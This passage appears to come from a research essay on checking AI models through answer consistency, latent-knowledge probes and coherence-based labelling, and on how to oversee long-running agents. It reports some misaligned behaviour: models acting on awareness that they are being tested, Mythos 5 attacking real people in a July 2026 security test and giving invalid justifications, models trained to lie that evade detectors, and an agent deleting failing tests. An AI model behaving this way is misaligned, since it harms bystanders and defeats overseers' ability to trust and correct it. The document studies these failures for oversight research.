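A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily change its answer. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for its own models, which give some idea of how often it might. In 43% of the company's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% of those for Claude Opus 5, a judge model linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the audited model made. cheema complains that the company gave little indication of how far, or in which direction, this awareness changed the models' behaviour.

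Repeated sampling partly avoids the problem of a model answering differently when it detects signs of a test. If the software draws every sample from the user's own prompt, the model receives the same input each time, so the extra answers can't differ systematically from the one the user sees. But the overseer still has to decide how much disagreement should trigger a flag, usually from the results of earlier tests.

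### Searching for truth by its consistency

Some researchers have a more ambitious aim, which is to use coherence to find out which answers a model represents as true, even if it outputs something else, without giving it any examples labeled true or false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed doing this with logical consistency. If "Cats are mammals" is true, its denial must be false. They argue that few features inside a model other than truth follow this rule.

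Their method, contrast-consistent search, has four steps:

1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Record the model's internal state for each version, and subtract the average state of all the "Yes" versions or all the "No" versions. This removes most of the difference that comes from the words themselves.
3. Train a probe to turn each state into a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the statement is true.
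4. Adjust the probe until its numbers are consistent and confident.

The last step minimises a loss, a penalty averaged over all the questions. If p⁺ is the probe's number for the "Yes" version and p⁻ its number for the "No" version, the loss for one question is

$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+,\, p^-\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises it unless at least one of the numbers is close to 0:

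| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

Across five models and ten question sets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one label. A probe trained on marked answers reached 83.7%, so the internal states contained much more information than the consistency rule recovered.

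In the most relevant test for oversight, Burns and colleagues tried to mislead models by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. So the probe could recover right answers from a model that was giving wrong ones. However, the prompts didn't mislead most of the other models, which leaves little evidence beyond UnifiedQA.

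The loss also doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true". For each test set, the researchers tried both and reported the higher accuracy. An overseer without an answer key couldn't do that, although the researchers outline a way that could, in principle, settle the choice without one.

### Other features that pass the same test

The strongest criticism came from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Their paper, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), proved that any yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy the loss perfectly. For example, a probe could output 1 for the "Yes" version and 0 for the "No" version when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. Both terms of the loss would then be zero for every question, although the probe would have learned nothing about truth.

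This proves only that such probes can exist, but in experiments training often found them. The researchers asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive, and randomly added "Banana" to half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many probes instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

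In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, and the probes learned her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. A third prompt showed Alice answering wrongly whenever a text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism, but didn't give her opinion on the question being asked. Almost half of the probes then answered questions about companies wrongly, as she would have, but did well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

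The consistency rule may also have contributed little to the original success. Principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most, does not use the rule, but it agreed with contrast-consistent search far more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would have. Both methods seem to find whichever feature is most prominent in the contrast pairs, which is sometimes truth.

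Adding more rules of logic might exclude "Banana" and "Shed", but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues doubt that it would exclude Alice. A model that predicts text needs to represent what different people believe, and a person's beliefs can be consistent with each other and still false. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) instead proposes sorting the internal states into clusters and normalising each cluster separately, which should make distracting features less prominent. But this provides no criterion for selecting the model's own knowledge over a character's opinion.

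### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, responded with a richer kind of coherence. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization, labels a whole set of claims at once, looking for labels that the model can predict from one another. It scores a set D of claims x and labels y by

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_{i} \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D_{-i}\big) - I(D)$$

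Here $D_{-i}$ is every labelled claim except the i-th, I(D) counts contradictions between labels, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high when the model assigns a high probability to each label, given all the other labelled claims.

For example, suppose a model has to label four claims as true or false. The first pair is "honesty is more harmless than lying" and its reverse. The second is "writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests" and its reverse. Either claim in each pair could be the true one, so four sets of labels are logically consistent. In two of these sets, the honest choice wins in one pair and loses in the other, so the labels don't help to predict each other. In the other two, it wins both or loses both. The model assigns a higher probability to the set where it wins both because of what the model has learned about the word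 "harmless".

Because trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, the algorithm starts with a few random labels, often eight. It then picks one claim at a time, gives it the label the model finds most probable, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls, so that it can recover from early mistakes. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

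This table compares the results with those for models trained on other labels, and with contrast-consistent search:

| Task | Internal coherence maximization | Human or correct labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school arithmetic | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Judging answers to TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
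| Guessing which blogger is male | 79.7% | 80.5% | not reported |

The labels for helpful replies came from individual annotators, so they contained mistakes. On the last task, people were right only about 60% of the time, so it is a rare test of a skill at which the model outperforms its supervisors. Wen and colleagues also used the algorithm to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

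The TruthfulQA result is notable because semantic entropy does little better than chance on that benchmark. A popular myth can be the model's most probable answer to one question and still fit badly with a set of correctly labelled claims. The two results aren't directly comparable, since semantic entropy is meant to detect a model's own errors, while the other method is used to label answers supplied with the test. The researchers also couldn't check whether the test had appeared in the model's training data.

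The algorithm can only find concepts that are already prominent in the model. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers poems that mention the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The algorithm did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason, proving that the approach succeeds when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that produced the data.

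Coherence also doesn't guarantee truth. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used the same algorithm to recover the opinions of different groups. The algorithm's labels worked as well as the groups' real answers, with 71.7% accuracy against 71.2% on one set of survey questions and 81.9% against 81.0% on another. This is promising for representing different views, but it supports the objection about Alice, because each group's opinions are coherent even though they conflict with those of other groups.

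### Harder tests of label-free methods

These benchmarks have several convenient features that real oversight lacks. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces datasets without those features and tests contrast-consistent search and several other methods, including one related to internal coherence maximization that takes less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy.

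One dataset contained political statements that varied in factual correctness and political leaning. The task was to predict correctness, but almost every method's predictions matched the statements' leaning better. On arithmetic problems, adding a character who agreed with one of the solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points.

In another test, the methods had to pick out malicious sequences of computer commands after training on examples that were 99% or 100% safe, as an overseer's examples might be when threats are rare. No label-free method had an AUROC above 0.75. The best result, 0.87, came from a probe trained on labeled answers to a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, but the same approach reached only 0.67 on a smaller model.

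The last dataset mixed arithmetic with statements of political values, which have no correct answer. A useful method would give confident scores only to the arithmetic. The researchers measured how much of the spread in each method's scores came from the arithmetic. A share of 50% would mean equal confidence in both kinds of statement, and every label-free method scored below 60%.

Canavan and colleagues warn that people might not notice such failures, such as a probe learning political leaning instead of truth, because they would use these methods where they have no answer key. The experiments used Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters and didn't include models that deliberately interfere with the method. Larger models might do better.

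### Access, cost and long tasks

The checks an overseer can run also depend on their access to the model. A customer who can only send questions can compare repeated answers. Top-answer confidence requires token probabilities, and contrast-consistent search requires the model's internal states. Internal coherence maximization requires probabilities from a pretrained model and, for the full method, the ability to fine-tune it. An outside auditor may have to rely on the simplest checks unless the developer cooperates.

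Sampling also takes a lot of compute. In the invented example, ten extra answers per question add up to 100,000, or more than 400 for every error found. The Bayesian method of Ciosek and colleagues might reduce that to about 250 per error. An overseer could also sample only when a mistake would do serious harm. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) points to probes that avoid repeated sampling for long answers, but these need access to the model's internal states.

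The method is harder still to apply to long tasks. Many models now work as agents that browse the internet, write and run code, and use other tools for hours. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that effective monitoring should detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. For an agent, an alternative answer is a whole course of action, and running a day-long task ten more times takes ten more days of computing. Some actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, can't be safely repeated for comparison. The overseer would need a simulated copy of the setting, which might make the model more likely to suspect a test.

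Even if we could repeat a task as many times as we liked, it isn't clear how to compare the runs. Suppose a task has 20 decisions, with two acceptable options at each. There are then more than a million acceptable courses of action, so ten runs would almost certainly all differ. Semantic entropy would be at its maximum although nothing had gone wrong. Comparing only the final results can miss differences that matter. Two runs may both end with a program that passes all its tests, although one fixed the program and the other deleted the failing tests.

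An overseer could instead compare possible next steps before the agent carries out any of them. This takes much less work, and disagreement about whether to delete a file would be a good reason to pause. But a harmful plan can consist of steps that each look ordinary, and a harmful step that the model chooses every time would produce no disagreement.

Asking a model about an action is also a poor substitute for observing what it does. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated reruns of the test. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also often gave invalid reasons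 for believing that its targets were simulated. An overseer who had only checked whether its answers agreed with each other could have concluded that it understood the situation and would act accordingly.

Developers commonly have another model monitor an agent's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. This makes other sources of evidence more valuable, but comparing an agent's alternative courses of action can't yet replace monitoring.

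### Which second signal covers which gap

Other kinds of evidence can cover some of what repeated sampling misses:

| What sampling misses | Possible second signal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A misconception the model repeats | A classifier that reads the model's internal state | Needs marked answers and may fail on new subjects |
| An error peculiar to one model | A second model from a different family | Models share many errors |
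| A false answer given on purpose | Outside evidence, or the model's reported belief | Outside evidence may not exist, and some models report high belief in false answers |
| A harmful action an agent takes in every run | Records of what the agent did | Someone has to recognise the harm |

Internal classifiers are the best-tested option for detecting misconceptions. Cho and colleagues found that these classifiers had a large lead over semantic entropy on TruthfulQA but no lead on ordinary questions. Training on several question sets together made the classifiers transfer better, with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.91 on instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. They may need few marked answers. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, a simple classifier trained on 25 examples reached 90% of the score it got with all the data.

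Relying on internal classifiers to detect deliberate falsehoods is riskier. Asad and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cooney and others, in which detectors based on internal states or token probabilities performed substantially worse on models trained to lie than on models told to lie.

Evidence that doesn't come from the model, such as a document, an experiment or a formal proof check, can expose any of these errors. Overseers lack such evidence for most hard questions, so the few answers they can check should include some that the method didn't flag. In the invented example, checking 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged answers would turn up about 30 errors if 200 of the model's errors were consistent, and about 47 if 400 were. With 100 answers, the expected numbers would be about 3 and 5, too close to tell the two cases apart.
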